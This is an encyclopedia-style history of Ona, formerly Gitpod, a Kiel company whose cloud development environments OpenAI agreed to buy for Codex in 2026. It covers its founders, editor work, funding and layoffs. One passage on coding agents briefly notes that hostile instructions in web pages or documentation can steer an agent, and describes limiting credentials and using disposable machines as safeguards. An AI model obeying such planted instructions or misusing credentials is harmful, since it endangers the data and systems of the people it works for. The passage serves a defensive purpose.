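# Ona, formerly Gitpod: the cloud development company OpenAI bought in 2026

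## What a cloud development environment is, and why coding agents need one

Ona was a software company from Kiel, in northern Germany, that supplied ready-made programming environments on remote computers, first to human developers and then to AI agents that write code. It was called Gitpod until September 2025. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would buy Ona and bring its technology into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ona wrote the same day that the deal still needed regulatory approval, so the two companies would stay separate until it closed. Ona's staff would then join the Codex team.

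### What a program needs before it runs

Source code cannot run on its own. To run it, a programmer needs the right version of the programming language, since a program written for a newer version may use functions that an older one lacks. The code also relies on libraries, which are ready-made code written by other people. A program often needs hundreds of them, each with its own versions. Most business software also needs a running database to read from and write to. Private libraries, databases and outside services usually require a credential, such as a password, key or access token, to prove that the user or program may connect.

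A small online shop, for example, might be written in JavaScript, run on version 20 of Node.js (the program that executes JavaScript outside a browser), and keep its orders in a PostgreSQL database. A new colleague copies the code to a laptop and tries to install the libraries, but one of them comes from the company's private package store, and nobody has given the colleague an access key. Once that is sorted out, the shop starts and then crashes because the laptop still has Node.js 16 from an older project. The colleague installs version 20, which may well break the older project. The shop starts again but stops because it can't connect to a database. PostgreSQL isn't installed on the laptop, and the version available for download is newer than the one the rest of the team uses.

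None of these faults is in the code. Each can be fixed, but often only the last person who ran into it knows how. In *Lab 1*, a tutorial for new users, Ona estimates that setting up a project by hand takes hours and says that these set-ups drift over time. Two laptops that once matched can differ months later, so that a program runs on one and fails on the other. Programmers call this the "works on my machine" problem.

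### A written configuration and a remote machine

A cloud development environment is a remote computer that already has a project's code, tools and settings, and that a developer opens from a browser or an editor. A file in the project's repository, the folder that the version-control program Git tracks, defines this environment. The typical file in Ona's tutorial is about fifteen lines long. It specifies a base image, a stored snapshot of an operating system with a language and core tools; this one includes Node.js 20. It also lists the command that installs the libraries and the editor extensions the team uses. A second file starts PostgreSQL 15 and the project's own web server, and checks that each responds.

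Those two files address most of the problems on the colleague's laptop. They are also stored with the code, so the team reviews and records changes to the set-up just as it does changes to the program. When the team moves to a newer Node.js, somebody edits one line and every new environment uses that version.

The colleague still types on the laptop, in an IDE (integrated development environment), a program for writing, running and debugging code. Microsoft's VS Code is a common example. The IDE connects to a virtual machine, which is a computer imitated in software. One physical server can host many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, memory and disk. Inside the virtual machine runs a container, a package of programs, libraries and settings that runs separately from other containers but shares the core of the machine's operating system with them. This sharing lets containers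 start quickly, but it also leaves them less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Ona gives each environment its own virtual machine. A sandbox is any place to run code that is isolated so the code cannot affect other systems, and both virtual machines and containers can serve as sandboxes.

The file format is an open standard that Ona does not own. According to containers.dev, the standard's website, a development container can run on a local computer or in a private or public cloud. The written configuration would therefore have fixed most of the web shop's problems on the laptop itself. Using a remote machine also standardizes the hardware, since two people who choose the same class of machine get the same processor and memory, up to 32 processor cores and 64 gigabytes in the example Ona gives. It also lets developers work from a borrowed laptop or a tablet and keeps experiments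 off their own computers.

Environments built from the same file can still differ slightly. If the file specifies only "Node.js 20", two environments built months apart may have different releases of version 20. Ona warns that conflicting add-ons can also make the build fail. If that happens, it starts a temporary recovery container where the developer can read the logs and repair the file.

Building an environment from scratch takes time, so vendors offer prebuilds, which prepare an environment before anyone opens it. Ona takes a snapshot of the finished container set-up, and new environments start from that snapshot, skipping the slow installation steps. Users of the code-hosting company GitLab can open their projects in Ona. GitLab's *Ona* compares prebuilding to having a server that continuously builds every branch (a separate line of work on the same code).

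Because environments start quickly, it is practical to use each one only once. Ona advises developers to create an environment for each task, save the result to Git and then delete the environment. According to Ona's *Development environments*, the user picks a branch and a class of machine, Ona sets up the machine and the container, and a person or an agent does the work. By default, the environment stops after 30 minutes without activity. Stopping it preserves the disk, so work can resume later. Deleting it is permanent and destroys any work the user hasn't saved to Git.

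### Whose cloud it runs in

"The cloud" here means computers in data centres that companies rent from a provider such as Amazon Web Services. Each machine is rented through an account, and the account holder pays the bill, sets the network rules and decides who may log in.

A cloud development environment can run in the vendor's cloud account or in the customer's. In the vendor's account, the customer can start work within minutes of signing up, but its source code sits on machines that the vendor administers. In the customer's account, the vendor's software creates the same kind of machines, usually inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a network isolated from the cloud provider's other tenants. The environments can then reach the company's internal databases without opening them to the outside, but the customer pays for the machines and takes on some of the work of running them. Ona sold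 both arrangements, the second to large companies.

OpenAI calls its plan with Ona "customer-controlled execution". Agents run inside the customer's cloud, while OpenAI supplies "the intelligence and orchestration", meaning the AI model and the service that assigns and tracks the work. The customer controls the machine, its network and its keys, but if the model runs on OpenAI's servers, any code the agent reads has to be sent there.

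### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Its core is a language model, which takes in and produces text. The model cannot open a file by itself, so an ordinary program around it opens files for it.

Suppose the web shop rejects postal codes that contain a space, and someone types this in as a task. The surrounding program sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, such as a search for "postal code" in the repository. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request for one of the files, then an edit to it, then the command that runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the program sends the error message back to the model, and the loop continues until the tests pass or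 the agent stops without a solution. The result is a diff, a list of lines added and removed. The agent can submit the diff as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code, which a person reviews. The user doesn't see the loop. When OpenAI launched its cloud agent in May 2025, users entered a prompt and got a diff back after eight to ten minutes, as the programmer and blogger Willison wrote in *OpenAI Codex* (2025).

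Running the tests is the step that requires a full environment. An agent that can only read and edit code cannot check its work. To run the web shop's tests, it needs what the new colleague needed: Node.js 20, the libraries, a database and some credentials. If the database is missing, a person can ask a colleague, but an unattended agent may spend an hour on the problem or hand in a change that it never ran. Ona made a similar argument when it announced the sale, writing that agents need a computer, as humans do, and that they also need context, access and tools. Ona had an interest in saying so because it sold such computers, but the point follows from how the loop works.

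That computer has to stay on. Closing a laptop puts it to sleep, which stops any agent running on it. This mattered little while tasks were short. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article about Codex's 2025 launch from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, said a task might take 30 minutes. By June 2026, OpenAI said Codex's most valuable work took hours or days. A machine in a data centre is the obvious place to run tasks that long.

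Credentials are harder to handle. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use whatever the developer can use, which might include the credentials for the live customer database. The model can make mistakes, and a hostile instruction in a web page or a library's documentation can steer it. It is safer to give the agent only the credentials its task requires, for as short a time as possible, and vendors do this in different ways. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes secrets available to the script that prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. The script can log in to the private library store, but the agent cannot use the same login to fetch another private library later. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, lets sessions of its own agent use certain stored secrets over the network without revealing them to the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud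 environments*. When Ona builds a container, it exposes a secret only to the build step that requests it, but the company warns that a command within that step can write the secret to disk and so leave a copy in the finished image.

Last, the machine should be disposable. An agent may delete the wrong folder or install something that breaks the project, and the user can then delete the environment and start another. Separate environments also let several agents work on the same project at once without overwriting each other's files. OpenAI calls Ona's environments "persistent", which is compatible with being disposable, since the disk survives stops and restarts during a task and the user discards it afterwards. Deleting an environment undoes only what happened inside it. It can't restore a database the agent emptied elsewhere or recall an email sent to a customer, so limited credentials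 and human review are still necessary.

### Codex on the user's machine and in OpenAI's cloud

The name Codex covers OpenAI's coding agent and the apps and cloud service around it. OpenAI earlier used the name for a 2021 model that turned plain English into code, which it withdrew in 2023. The current Codex dates from spring 2025, and OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026.

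Codex can work on the user's own machine or in the cloud. On the user's machine, it runs through a command-line tool, an IDE extension or a desktop app, which was called ChatGPT by August 2026, as Willison noted in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026). It works on the user's own files, normally inside a sandbox that limits what its commands can read or change. Codex Cloud runs tasks on remote machines instead. The user connects an account at GitHub, the site where many projects keep their repositories, and Codex can then work on several tasks at once in the background, as OpenAI's *Codex web* explains. Since the end of September 2026, users have also been able to reuse a prepared environment and steer a running task from a phone, as VeitB announced in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

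A coding agent can therefore do without a cloud environment when the task is short and somebody is sitting at the computer. It needs one for long, parallel or unattended work, and OpenAI already had a service for that, Codex Cloud, before it agreed to buy Ona. But in June 2026 OpenAI still defined Codex Cloud as an environment that OpenAI manages. A bank that wanted agents to work inside its own cloud account could install the command-line tool on a machine there. It would then have had to prepare, secure and clean up that machine for every task and every developer, which Ona's software did for its customers.

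## Origins in Kiel: the founders and the first Gitpod, to 2020

The software that Ona later sold to banks was the first product of TypeFox, a small consultancy in Kiel that built programming tools for other companies. TypeFox's founders, Sven Efftinge, Moritz Eysholdt and Jan Köhnlein, were developing it by mid-2017 and opened it to the public as Gitpod in July 2018. It became a separate company in October 2020. Some accounts differ on the founders and the date. For the Taiwanese news site iThome, 陳 (2026) named Johannes Landgraf and Christian Weichel as the founders and 2020 as the year in *OpenAI收購Ona，打造企業AI代理人雲端執行環境*. Both held leading posts at Ona, but Weichel had joined TypeFox as an engineer, and Landgraf arrived about two years after the public launch.

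### TypeFox and the Theia editor

Efftinge, Eysholdt and Köhnlein founded TypeFox in 2016, according to Gitpod's *By Developers For Developers*, an early page about the team. Efftinge was a project lead and software architect at the firm itemis from 2008 to 2015, according to The Org's *Sven Efftinge*. The three had worked together for more than ten years before they started Gitpod, one of its investors wrote in Speedinvest's *Ready-to-Code* (2020). Their joint projects included Xtext, a framework for designing small programming languages that serve a single field. TypeFox earned money by advising on such tools and building them to order.

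Gitpod grew out of another of these projects, Theia, an open-source framework for building IDEs. TypeFox started it with the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. The Eclipse Foundation (2020), the non-profit that hosts Theia, dates the start to 2016, while Efftinge dates it to early 2017. At that time VS Code used web technology but ran only as a desktop program. Efftinge explained in *Theia* (2017) that neither VS Code nor its rival Atom could run in a browser while the code sat on a remote machine.

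Theia could run on a laptop or in the cloud because its developers split the IDE into two programs. The front end draws the windows and menus, and the back end reads the files and runs the commands. On a laptop, both run on the same machine. In the cloud, the front end runs in a browser tab and exchanges messages with a back end on a server. Theia reused Microsoft's work for much of the rest. Its text editor was Monaco, which VS Code also uses. It also supported Microsoft's Language Server Protocol, a standard that lets a separate program handle language-specific tasks for an editor, such as finding where a function is defined, so Theia didn't need new code for every language.

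But Theia was hard for most people to try. Eysholdt admitted in *Gitpod* (2018) that anyone who wanted to use it had to copy its source code, build it and run it on their own machine. A browser-based editor also needs a server that already holds the project's code and tools, so TypeFox built Gitpod to supply one.

### The beta of 2018

Efftinge announced Gitpod's public beta on 31 July 2018, after what he described as more than a year of intensive work. Eysholdt called Gitpod a new division of TypeFox and promised clients that the consulting would continue. Weichel, who joined at about this time, recalled in PodRocket's *Gitpod with Chris Weichel* (2022) that he was the second engineer on what was still a prototype.

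Efftinge presented the Gitpod beta as an extension of GitHub, whose website offered only limited editing, so developers had to switch to their own machines for small jobs. He wrote in *Gitpod* (2018) that Gitpod would spare them the switch, and he denied that it aimed to replace desktop development. When Landgraf announced the sale in June 2026, he said Ona had started from the belief that software development should not be "trapped on a single laptop". That describes what the company later sold better than it describes the beta.

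The ambition had grown by the time Gitpod left beta on 5 April 2019. Efftinge's launch post, *Introducing Gitpod*, promised a complete development environment in the cloud and set out the prices. Open-source work was free for up to 100 hours a month, and private work required a subscription. Much of the effort was still going into the editor. In that release the team merged 146 changes into Gitpod itself and 206 into Theia, according to Gitpod's release notes, *April 2019* (2019).

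### From a web address to a running project

The launch version is easiest to follow with an example. Take the small online shop from the previous section, written in JavaScript with a PostgreSQL database, and suppose that all its libraries are public. Its owner adds a file called `.gitpod.yml` to the repository:

```
image: gitpod/workspace-postgres
tasks:
  - init: npm install
    command: npm start
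ports:
  - port: 3000
    onOpen: open-preview
```

The first line selects an image that Gitpod maintained, with common programming tools and a PostgreSQL server that starts automatically. The `init` entry contains the slow work that Gitpod can do in advance, here installing the libraries. The `command` entry starts the shop once somebody opens the environment. The last lines make the editor show a preview of the shop's web pages as soon as its server responds.

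The owner also installs Gitpod's app on the GitHub repository. Whenever a colleague uploads a change to the main branch, Gitpod creates a prebuild by copying the new version into a container, running `npm install` and storing the result for that exact version of the code.

Later, a developer looking at the shop's page on GitHub types `gitpod.io/#` in front of the address, or clicks a button that a browser extension adds to the page. Gitpod identifies the repository and version from the address, starts a container from the stored result, and then runs `npm start`. Theia opens in the browser tab with the code, a full Linux terminal and the preview of the shop. When the work is done, the developer sends the changes to GitHub and closes the tab.

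What Gitpod did also depended on the page the developer started from. For a file, it opened the version on the screen. For an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, it created a new branch and drafted the message that would accompany the fix. For a pull request, it opened a review view that listed the changed files on the left and allowed comments between the lines.

Gitpod called each environment a workspace. Each workspace was a Kubernetes pod. Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines, and a pod is the unit in which it starts and supervises them. This probably explains the "pod" in the product's name. Nobody on the team had real experience with Kubernetes at the start, Weichel said in Console's *Interview with Christian Weichel*, and learning to run it at scale took a long time. The company replaced this design years later.

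### What prebuilds saved, and what they cost

Gitpod added prebuilds, which the beta lacked, when it launched in April 2019. A few weeks earlier, Weichel had explained the idea by comparing it with continuous integration, in which a project is automatically built and tested after each change. A prebuild produces a development environment instead of a test report and a finished program.

In *Prebuild your workspaces* (2019), Weichel asked whether prebuilds were new and answered "Probably not." He wrote that versions of the idea had existed before, and that Theia and Docker, the standard container software, now made it practical. Gitpod (2020) nevertheless claimed in a press release the next year to have "invented the notion of pre-builds". Weichel's account is more believable, since he worked on the feature and had no reason to play it down.

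Three figures for the time Gitpod saved come from people who worked for the company or were about to, and they measure different things. In August 2019, Efftinge's *Continuous Dev Environments* showed a terminal message, displayed after a prebuild, that he had just saved five minutes of watching his code build. In 2020, Landgraf's *Leaving Target Partners to join Gitpod as Chief Commercial Officer* reported that Gitpod's engineers could start work on any branch of their own product in less than 15 seconds. Weichel said on the PodRocket podcast in 2022 that three days of work now took 30 seconds. A developer may wait five minutes for a build several times a day, but a newcomer who might need three days to set up a difficult project by hand does so only once per project and computer.

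Manual setup could fail altogether. Gitpod (2019) opened a guide for project owners with a writer who installed one missing package after another for a new kind of database, ran out of free time and never got it to run.

But somebody still had to solve such problems before Gitpod could repeat the solution, and most of the guide explains how. If a tool was missing from the standard image, the owner had to write a second file that added it. Some web servers accepted connections only from the computer they ran on, so previews didn't work until the owner changed the server's settings. A project with two terminals could fail because the second started a program before the first had finished installing its libraries. Everyone with access to the repository could read the configuration file, so the guide suggested keeping passwords and tokens out of it and using a short script that prompted each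 user for the token and saved it for later environments.

This trade-off suited projects with many contributors, but not a developer working alone on one machine. Open-source projects and tutorials benefited most. Tinyraytracer, a C++ course on drawing three-dimensional scenes, was an early user and had Gitpod buttons next to individual steps. A student who clicked one got the code for that step, already built, with the finished picture on the screen.

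### Opening the code in August 2020

Gitpod was closed-source for its first two years, although its editor was open source. On 25 August 2020 the company published the code under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which lets anyone read, change and run the software. Anyone who offers a changed version as an online service must give the users of that service the changed code.

Efftinge and Landgraf (2020), in *Gitpod is now Open Source*, wrote that they opened the code so that outsiders could contribute, users could see what the software did, and developers could fit it into their own systems more easily. They added that Gitpod had been their only closed project in ten years and that it was "a relief" to change that. Weichel told Console that a main motive was to inspire trust, which matters for a service that holds its customers' source code. Competition from GitHub, which was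 testing its own cloud environments, Codespaces, may also have been a factor. In its press release, Gitpod contrasted itself with Codespaces, saying that Gitpod was open, could run on customers' own servers, and worked with GitHub's rivals GitLab and Bitbucket as well as GitHub.

In the same press release, Gitpod called itself the industry's first open-source solution for automated, prebuilt environments. The claim depends on the word "prebuilt", because Eclipse Che, an open-source cloud IDE to which Red Hat contributed, already existed and had adopted Theia as its editor. Gitpod also said that "hundreds of thousands" of developers already used it and that more than 200,000 had registered. The second figure is safer, though a registered user may have opened Gitpod only once.

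Weichel described the model as "open core", in which most of the code has an open licence but some features for larger customers do not. Outsiders could read the code for those features but needed a separate licence to use or modify it. The edition for customers' own servers had proprietary terms, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Gitpod Self-Hosted Free License Terms 2020*. This edition was free for any number of users, but an administrator's dashboard, shared live sessions and unlimited prebuilds required a paid licence. Efftinge and Landgraf wrote that unlimited prebuilds made disposable environments possible, so companies that ran Gitpod themselves had to pay for the feature that most distinguished it.

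### Which founding date is right

Gitpod GmbH, a German limited company, was formed after the open-source release. It dates from 1 October 2020 and had a share capital of 25,000 euros, the ordinary minimum for a company of this type, according to the register data in Implisense's *Gitpod GmbH*. The legal notice on Ona's website, Gitpod's *Imprint*, still names Gitpod GmbH and gives the same entry in the Kiel register, so the 2025 rebranding did not change the German company's name.

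Before October 2020, Gitpod was a business inside TypeFox. The Eclipse Foundation introduced Efftinge as Gitpod's CEO and co-founder in March of that year, but the August press release still used the name "Gitpod by TypeFox". Dietrich and Spönemann wrote in *The next chapter of TypeFox* (2021) that TypeFox separated Gitpod and let it grow on venture capital because it did not earn its money from consulting. The two took over the consultancy because its three founders were busy with Gitpod.

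*Gitpod*, a page on the investor General Catalyst's jobs site, gives the founding year as 2016, which is when TypeFox began. Niggehoff (2022), in *25 million euros for Gitpod*, gives 2020, which is correct for the company, but wrongly calls the investor Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, a co-founder and former CEO of Gitpod.

Landgraf had no part in the product's first two years, but he has some claim to be called a founder because he was there when the business became a separate company. Efftinge later wrote of having "teamed up with Johannes for Gitpod". A week after Gitpod GmbH was registered, however, Speedinvest listed Efftinge, Eysholdt and Köhnlein as the founders and wrote that Landgraf had recently joined as chief commercial officer. By the time Ona launched on the website Product Hunt, Landgraf was introducing himself as its co-founder and CEO. Weichel has a weaker claim.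 He joined TypeFox as an employee about two years before the split, and on PodRocket he describes himself as an early engineer.

### From Efftinge to Landgraf

Landgraf had studied finance in Maastricht, then taken a master's degree in computer science at University College London, and had worked for KPMG and Allianz Capital Partners, according to The Org's *Johannes Landgraf*. In late 2017 he joined Target Partners, a German venture capital firm, where he specialised in software for developers. In 2020 he heard Weichel explain at GoDays, a programming conference, how Gitpod's engineers used Gitpod to build Gitpod. He called it the leanest and most automated set-up he had seen for software made of many separate services, and left Target Partners after two and a half years to join Gitpod.

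Weichel had a doctorate in human-computer interaction from Lancaster University, according to his conference biography on Sched, *Christian Weichel*. Before TypeFox, he spent three years as a system architect at a Bosch spin-off that made internet-connected devices. He told PodRocket that he had wanted a more authentic start-up than one spun out of a company worth billions. By early 2021 he led Gitpod's five-person engineering team, and he later became chief technology officer.

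Efftinge was the first chief executive, but he shared the job with Landgraf almost from the time Gitpod became independent. They made the arrangement official in March 2022 in *Two CEOs are Better Than One*, writing that it had existed informally for a year and a half. Efftinge looked after the product, while Landgraf handled sales, fundraising, operations and finance. They argued that two people with different skills leave fewer gaps, can put off hiring more executives and are less likely to burn out. They conceded that the model works only if the two trust each other completely and divide decisions clearly.

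Efftinge officially held the post for six months. In August 2022 he told the staff that he would give it up, and from September he worked as an engineer again, with the title of technical fellow and a seat on the board. In *Sven's new role* (2022), he explained that he had moved into management reluctantly and did not enjoy managing people, and that coding a little more that spring and summer had reminded him what he was good at.

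Landgraf then led the company alone until he sold it to OpenAI. Weichel was still chief technology officer after the company changed its name, when he appeared on *Five Slot Machines at Once*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud. Of the three original founders, Eysholdt kept the most formal role. The legal notice on Ona's website lists him and Kai Klasen, but not Landgraf, as the managing directors and thus legal representatives of the German company, Gitpod GmbH.

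## Funding, customers and layoffs, 2020 to 2023

Gitpod announced its first outside investment on 8 October 2020, a week after it became a separate company. By the end of 2022 it had raised $41 million in three rounds and recorded 750,000 sign-ups. In January 2023, less than twelve weeks after announcing the third round, Landgraf laid off more than a quarter of the staff.

### The three rounds

Gitpod raised $3 million in a seed round, the small investment with which many start-ups begin. Speedinvest led the round, and two other venture capital firms, Crane Venture Partners and Vertex Ventures US, took part. It was Gitpod's first outside funding, according to the company's press release, *Gitpod raises 3m USD seed funding announces native integration with GitLab* (2020).

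Six months later the company raised another $13 million, apparently without planning to. Efftinge and Landgraf (2021) wrote in *Next Chapter for Gitpod* that they did not need the money but reconsidered after a call in November 2020 from Steve Herrod of General Catalyst, an American investment firm. Herrod had spent the night before automating a Python set-up with Gitpod. General Catalyst led the round, and Herrod became the first outsider on Gitpod's board. SiliconANGLE's *Automated development environment startup Gitpod raises $13M* (2021) reported that the company intended to spend the money on its automated environments business, its open-source community and partnerships.

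Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder and former chief executive of GitHub, led the $25 million third round. Landgraf (2022) wrote in *The future of writing software happens in Cloud Development Environments (CDEs)* that it was his largest investment in a private company. Preston-Werner and Juliet Bailin of General Catalyst joined the board, according to the press release published by CIO Influence as *Gitpod Raises a $25 Million Series A to Build Cloud Development Environments*.

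| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors named | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 (seed) | $3 million | Speedinvest | Crane Venture Partners, Vertex Ventures US | Not disclosed |
| 8 April 2021 | $13 million | General Catalyst | Speedinvest, Crane, Vertex | Not disclosed |
| 3 November 2022 (Series A) | $25 million | Tom Preston-Werner | General Catalyst, Speedinvest, Crane, Vertex, Pebblebed, GTMfund, MongoDB Ventures, Tobi Lütke (Shopify), Olivier Pomel (Datadog), Kent Beck | Triple the earlier valuation; no figure given |

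VentureBeat's *Gitpod looks to advance cloud developer environments* called the 2021 round a seed round, while the start-up database Dealroom lists it as a Series A, the name Gitpod gave to the 2022 round. The amounts raised are not in doubt and add up to $41 million. TrueUp, another database, listed the same total in July 2026 and dated the latest funding to 2022, so Gitpod seems to have disclosed no later round. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source developer platform startup Gitpod raises $25M* (2022) gave a total of $14 million including the new money, which cannot be right because the new round alone was $25 million.

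Gitpod never published a valuation. Landgraf (2023) told staff in *Building for the long run* only that the Series A had tripled it. Dealroom estimated the company's value in November 2022 at 155 to 232 million Australian dollars, or roughly $100–150 million. That is four to six times the amount raised, which suggests that Dealroom used a rule of thumb for the share of a company such a round normally buys, so the estimate is a poor basis for judging what OpenAI later paid.

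### Sign-ups and well-known names

Gitpod reported more than 250,000 registered developers in an October 2020 press release, up from more than 200,000 that August. It claimed 350,000 users in April 2021 and more than 750,000 in November 2022. The company described these 750,000 as developers who used the platform in its Series A press release, but Landgraf more carefully told VentureBeat that 750,000 people had "signed up".

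Sign-up totals can include people who have stopped using the product, and the funding announcements didn't give the number of active or paying users. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* reports the company's claim that it had served 2 million developers by June 2026, but that total also doesn't show how many were active or paying.

Based on the totals, Gitpod gained roughly 17,000 registrations a month in the half-year before its $13 million round in 2021 and 21,000 a month in the nineteen months after it. Interest was steady, but registrations did not surge after the funding. In April 2021 Efftinge and Landgraf predicted that by 2023 disposable cloud environments would be as common as continuous integration. In November 2022 Landgraf conceded to VentureBeat that they had not yet reached mass adoption.

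Gitpod named impressive companies in these years, but it is unclear how many of them paid. VentureBeat's *Gitpod nabs 13m for cloud based open source software development platform* listed Google, Amazon, Facebook, Uber, Intel and GitLab. Gitpod would not confirm that any of them was a paying customer, but Efftinge said that all of them had projects that used Gitpod, either for their own developers or for outside contributors. A company that publishes open-source code can meet that description by adding a Gitpod button to one repository. In November 2022, SiliconANGLE listed Google, Amazon Web Services, GitLab and the database company DataStax.

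Gitpod also named Shopify, Stripe and Slack in its Series A press release, but as companies "moving in the same direction", not as customers. The study-app company Quizlet is better documented as a customer. In March 2023 Gitpod published a customer story whose headline claimed that its product had raised developer satisfaction at Quizlet by 45 percentage points, according to a list of Gitpod's posts on Plushcap. Vendors choose which customers to write about, so the figure is weak evidence about the average customer.

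### What individuals and companies paid for

Individuals could use Gitpod's own cloud for free up to a monthly limit. In November 2021 the limit was 50 hours, half of what open-source developers had received at the 2019 launch. Fifty hours is about six full working days, enough for a student or an occasional contributor. Heavier users needed a subscription.

Companies could subscribe to the hosted service or install the software on their own servers, where they paid only for extras such as unlimited prebuilds.

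The free allowance also helped Gitpod sell to companies. Efftinge told VentureBeat in 2021 that individual engineers increasingly decided what their employers bought, so Gitpod had to win them over first. An engineer who liked the free version would then ask for it at work. Gitpod's argument to employers was that they were paying engineers for lost time. Its customers reported losing up to five hours a week per engineer to broken development environments, an eighth of a 40-hour week. Kent Beck, a well-known programmer and one of the new investors, put the loss at "tens of percent" of working time. Both estimates come from people with a reason to find the problem large, and the five-hour figure is a maximum.

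Few users seem to have become paying customers. Dealroom estimated that Gitpod's revenue tripled in 2022 but stayed below a million euros in every year from 2020 to 2023. With 750,000 registered users, that would be under 1.40 euros per user per year. These outside estimates may be too low, but they are consistent with Landgraf's remark about adoption.

In November 2022 Landgraf decided to replace the self-hosted product with a new cloud service for larger companies. Customers of such a service have to trust the vendor with their source code, and Gitpod had just passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks over a period of time whether a company's security controls work. Landgraf later admitted that he had given up immediate income for faster development and, he hoped, faster growth.

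### Codespaces and its advantages

Gitpod had many competitors by 2021. Red Hat had bought Codenvy, a company built on Eclipse Che, and CodeSandbox and Replit, which made browser-based coding tools, had recently raised $12.7 million and $20 million. GitHub's Codespaces, which VentureBeat singled out as similar to Gitpod in many ways, was the most dangerous competitor because Microsoft owned GitHub. Most of Gitpod's users kept their code on GitHub. Microsoft also made VS Code, the editor those users preferred, and ran the store where they got extensions, the add-ons that support a language or connect the editor to another tool.

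GitHub opened Codespaces to early users in 2020 but did not fully release it until the second half of 2021, when Gitpod sent a cake to mark the launch. GitLab, GitHub's main rival, had added Gitpod to its menus in October 2020, so developers could open a GitLab project or proposed change in a fresh environment from a drop-down list. This let GitLab offer an alternative to Codespaces without building one, and it gave Gitpod access to developers whom Microsoft did not serve.

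Gitpod also tried to avoid depending on any single editor. Its users could connect from VS Code on their own computers. From April 2022, according to launch dates on Product Hunt, they could also connect through JetBrains Gateway, a program for working on remote machines. Landgraf told VentureBeat later that year that Gitpod's business was preparing and managing environments, whatever editor people used. He also argued that moving work to a remote computer solved nothing if developers kept the same machine for months. Gitpod promoted the term "cloud development environment" for disposable environments.

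### An extension store outside Microsoft's control

Extensions were the first part of Microsoft's software that Gitpod had to replace. Users of Theia, Gitpod's original editor, requested support for VS Code extensions more than anything else, and by early 2020 Theia could run many of them. But Theia could not legally download them from Microsoft's store, because the store's terms, quoted by TechTarget, allowed people to install its extensions only in "Visual Studio Products and Services". DevClass reported that a later version of the terms explicitly covered GitHub Codespaces, so Codespaces users could install an extension with a click. Gitpod's *Open VSX* describes the workaround for Gitpod users, who had to find the extension file somewhere else and upload it by hand.

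Miro Spönemann and others at TypeFox, which Gitpod still belonged to, started work on an alternative to Microsoft's extension store in January 2020. Their Open VSX registry went online that April, according to the Eclipse Foundation, which then took it over from TypeFox. Any editor can use the registry, and companies can run a copy on their own network. But somebody has to publish each extension there as well as in Microsoft's store. Kosyakov (2021) wrote in *From Theia to OpenVSCode Server* that Open VSX had nearly all of the most popular extensions by October 2021. Anton Kosyakov led Gitpod's work on editors, so he had an interest in presenting the registry favourably.

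In February 2023 the Eclipse Foundation warned that it would shut down the free Open VSX registry by the end of May unless it found a lasting way to pay for it. In June a new working group took over the support. Its members included Google, Huawei, Salesforce and Siemens, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Open Source Alternative to Visual Studio Marketplace Avoids Decommission* (2023) reported. Google and Salesforce, like Gitpod, had products that relied on the registry. By April 2026 Open VSX served more than 300 million downloads a month, many to new editors built around AI, and the Foundation had begun selling a managed version, according to The New Stack's *Eclipse Foundation offers enterprise-grade open source alternative to Microsoft’s VS Code Marketplace* (2026).

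### Running VS Code itself

Theia resembled VS Code but was a separate program, so whenever Microsoft added functions for extensions, Theia's developers had to copy them. Kosyakov called this an increasing burden. By 2020 VS Code could work with code on a remote machine, which it couldn't do when TypeFox began Theia. Microsoft had published the browser part of this system but not the server part, and the browser part was of little use alone.

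In the summer of 2020, while adapting one of VS Code's file functions for Theia, Kosyakov began to understand the messages that the two parts exchange. He wrote a replacement for the missing server and had a first version running after four days. Gitpod's engineers spent the following months adding what the prototype lacked, such as a way to carry a user's settings from one environment to the next. They offered VS Code as an option in December 2020 and made it the default on 8 April 2021. The same day, Gitpod began letting users install system software and run Docker containers inside an environment, which many professional projects need. It then stopped supporting Theia.

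Other companies soon asked how Gitpod did it. On 28 September 2021 Gitpod released the server as a standalone open-source project, OpenVSCode Server, which anyone could start on their own machine with one command. GitLab, VMware, Uber and SAP were among its official backers. *VS Code in the browser for everyone* (Landgraf, Efftinge and Kosyakov, 2021) listed freedom from Microsoft's control as one of the project's aims. The engineers kept their additions separate and left Microsoft's code unchanged. An automatic job could then fetch Microsoft's latest changes and test the result every night, and Gitpod could release each new version on the same day as Microsoft.

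About a month later, Microsoft published its own server code. In *Thanks Microsoft for open-sourcing VS Code Server*, Huaroto, Kosyakov and Bichard (2021) welcomed the release, which came sooner than they had expected. They did not claim that Gitpod had pressured Microsoft into it, and the timing alone doesn't show whether it had. Gitpod replaced its own server with Microsoft's within days. After that, OpenVSCode Server added little more than encrypted connections and access to Open VSX, which it needed because Microsoft's extension store remained closed to other companies' products. Gitpod had avoided having to maintain an editor, but it still relied on Microsoft to keep VS Code's source code open.

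### The layoffs of January 2023

On 24 January 2023 Landgraf told staff that he was cutting 21 jobs, or 28 per cent of the team. That implies a workforce of about 75 before the cut and 54 after it.

Landgraf gave two reasons and took the blame for both. He had hired too many people in 2021 and early 2022, when interest rates were low and investors generous, because he assumed those conditions would last. Dropping the self-hosted product had also reduced Gitpod's short-term income and left it with a larger team than it needed. He wrote that he had the facts he needed to act in November, but that the Series A had given him "a false sense of security". The economy, which many technology companies blamed for their layoffs that winter, was only part of the cause at Gitpod.

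Employees with less than two years at Gitpod received five weeks' salary, and those who had stayed longer received at least ten, subject to local law. Everyone who left could keep their laptop. They also had ten years, up from 90 days, to use their share options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Options are worth something only if the shares rise above that price, so the longer period gave former employees a chance to benefit if the company was sold years later.

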